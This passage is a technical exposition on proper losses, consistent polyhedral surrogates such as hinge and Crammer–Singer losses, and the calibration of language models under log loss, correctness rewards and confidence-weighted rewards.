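Writing a proper loss as a mixture of cost-weighted errors does not extend in any simple form to more than two classes. With two classes, H is a curve over an interval, and every such curve is a sum of tents with one peak each. With three classes, H is a surface over a triangle, and the basic surfaces, those that cannot be split into a sum of differently shaped concave surfaces, can have arbitrarily complicated patterns of creases. Williamson and colleagues prove that any proper loss can be approximated as closely as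 one likes, up to constants, by a single basic loss. Listing the basic losses would therefore be hardly simpler than listing all proper losses.

One can still build some proper losses, but not all, from a smaller family. For example, Williamson and colleagues take a proper two-class loss for each pair of classes i and j, apply it to qᵢ/(qᵢ + qⱼ) whenever one of the two occurs, and add the results.

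### The problem that a piecewise-linear loss solves

A hinge loss that fails to find the most likely class may still solve another useful problem. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022), in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, show how to identify that problem. They study convex losses made of finitely many flat pieces, which include all the hinge losses above. For any such loss, some finite set of scores contains a best score for every distribution. Restricting the loss to these scores gives a loss on finitely many reports. They say that the original loss embeds this restricted loss.

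For the two-class hinge loss, at least one of the scores −1 and 1 minimizes the expected loss, whatever the label probabilities. The loss at these scores is 0 for the right label and 2 for the wrong one, so the hinge loss embeds twice the zero-one loss.

For the Crammer–Singer loss, it is enough to include equal scores and, for each class, scores that put it ahead of the others by 1. Equal scores always give a loss of 1, while a lead of 1 gives a loss of 0 if the leading class is correct and 2 if it is wrong. Halving these numbers gives a loss of 0 for a correct diagnosis, 1 for a wrong one and ½ for abstaining. The best policy is then to name the most likely class if its probability is above one half and otherwise to abstain. This would suit a doctor for whom ordering another test is half as bad as a wrong diagnosis, and it would lead the doctor to order one for the patient with the cough.

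*Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) proves a regret bound for the Crammer–Singer loss with this abstain option. The classifier predicts the highest-scoring class only if its lead exceeds a cut-off. According to the article, Zhang had earlier observed that the ordinary rule of picking the class with the highest score is consistent when some class always has a probability above one half.

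The Weston–Watkins loss embeds a problem in which each report is a division of the classes into ordered groups. When the class probabilities are (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the scores that minimize the expected loss put the first two classes together in the top group and the third below them.

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that every loss on finitely many reports is embedded by some piecewise-linear convex loss, so a consistent hinge-like loss exists for any such problem. Their construction produced one for top-k classification, where the classifier names k classes and is right if the correct one is among them. Yang and Koyejo had earlier shown that several hinge-like losses for this task were inconsistent, and suggested that perhaps no convex hinge-like loss could be consistent.

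Training rarely reaches the best scores exactly, so the rule that turns scores into reports must also give the right report for scores close to them. For the two-class hinge loss, consider a rule that assigns "ill" to scores of 1 or more and "healthy" to anything lower. It gives the right label at the best scores, but if a patient with a 90% chance of illness gets a score of 0.999, it gives the wrong label. Finocchiaro and colleagues therefore require a fixed minimum distance between any best score and any score that leads to a wrong report. They prove that a rule with this separation always exists, and that it gives the linear regret bound already mentioned for piecewise-linear losses.

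The embedding framework can also reduce the number of scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a piecewise-linear loss for the abstain problem that gives each class a binary code and uses one score per digit. For 1,000 possible diagnoses, it needs 10 scores, whereas reporting the whole distribution takes 999 free numbers.

### Language models

For a language model that answers questions, every possible text is a class. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) under log loss. The tokens' log losses add up to the log loss of the whole text, so this training elicits the whole distribution over texts.

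Developers often train models further by rewarding correct answers. Suppose a question has three candidate answers with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) of being right. A model that samples answers with these probabilities is right 34% of the time, while one that always gives the first answer is right 40% of the time. The reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the most likely answer, just as absolute loss is lowest when a forecaster gives the most likely answer a probability of 1. The model's sampling frequencies then put a probability of 1 on an answer that is wrong 60% of the time.

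One remedy is to have the model also state a probability q that its answer is right, and to subtract the squared loss of q from the reward. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The best stated probability is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the best answer is still the most likely one. This reward elicits the mode and its probability, but not the probabilities of the other answers.

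Putting too much weight on the confidence score can make a wrong answer earn more than the most likely one. If the squared loss counts double, the most likely answer, with p = 0.4, earns 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states a confidence of 0. Log loss creates this incentive at any weight if the best available answer is unlikely enough, because the entropy curve is infinitely steep at 0. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed combining correctness with a Brier score in 2025. They reported that this made models much better calibrated without lowering their accuracy, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse.

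Models that have only been pretrained may not need a separate confidence score. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 responses to each question and group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They take the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

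A model that had learned the true distribution over texts would be calibrated in this sense, because adding up the probabilities of all the texts that mean "Paris" gives the true probability of that answer. Real models fall short of this, so Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that requires less:

1. A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its log loss, which extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues. The adjustment here makes all the texts in the largest group more or less likely.
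2. Pretraining should already have found any such adjustment that is easy to learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings.

They prove the first step but only weaker versions of the other two, so the explanation as a whole is a conjecture.

They tested it in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many models trained further were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after further training on example answers, which also uses log loss. It became much worse after training on people's preferences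 between pairs of answers, which does not use a proper loss.

Writing out the reasoning first also made the models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems. This is expected from the third step, since a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. The pretrained models became underconfident. On grade-school problems their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the 50 samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were predicted most accurately tended to be the best calibrated.
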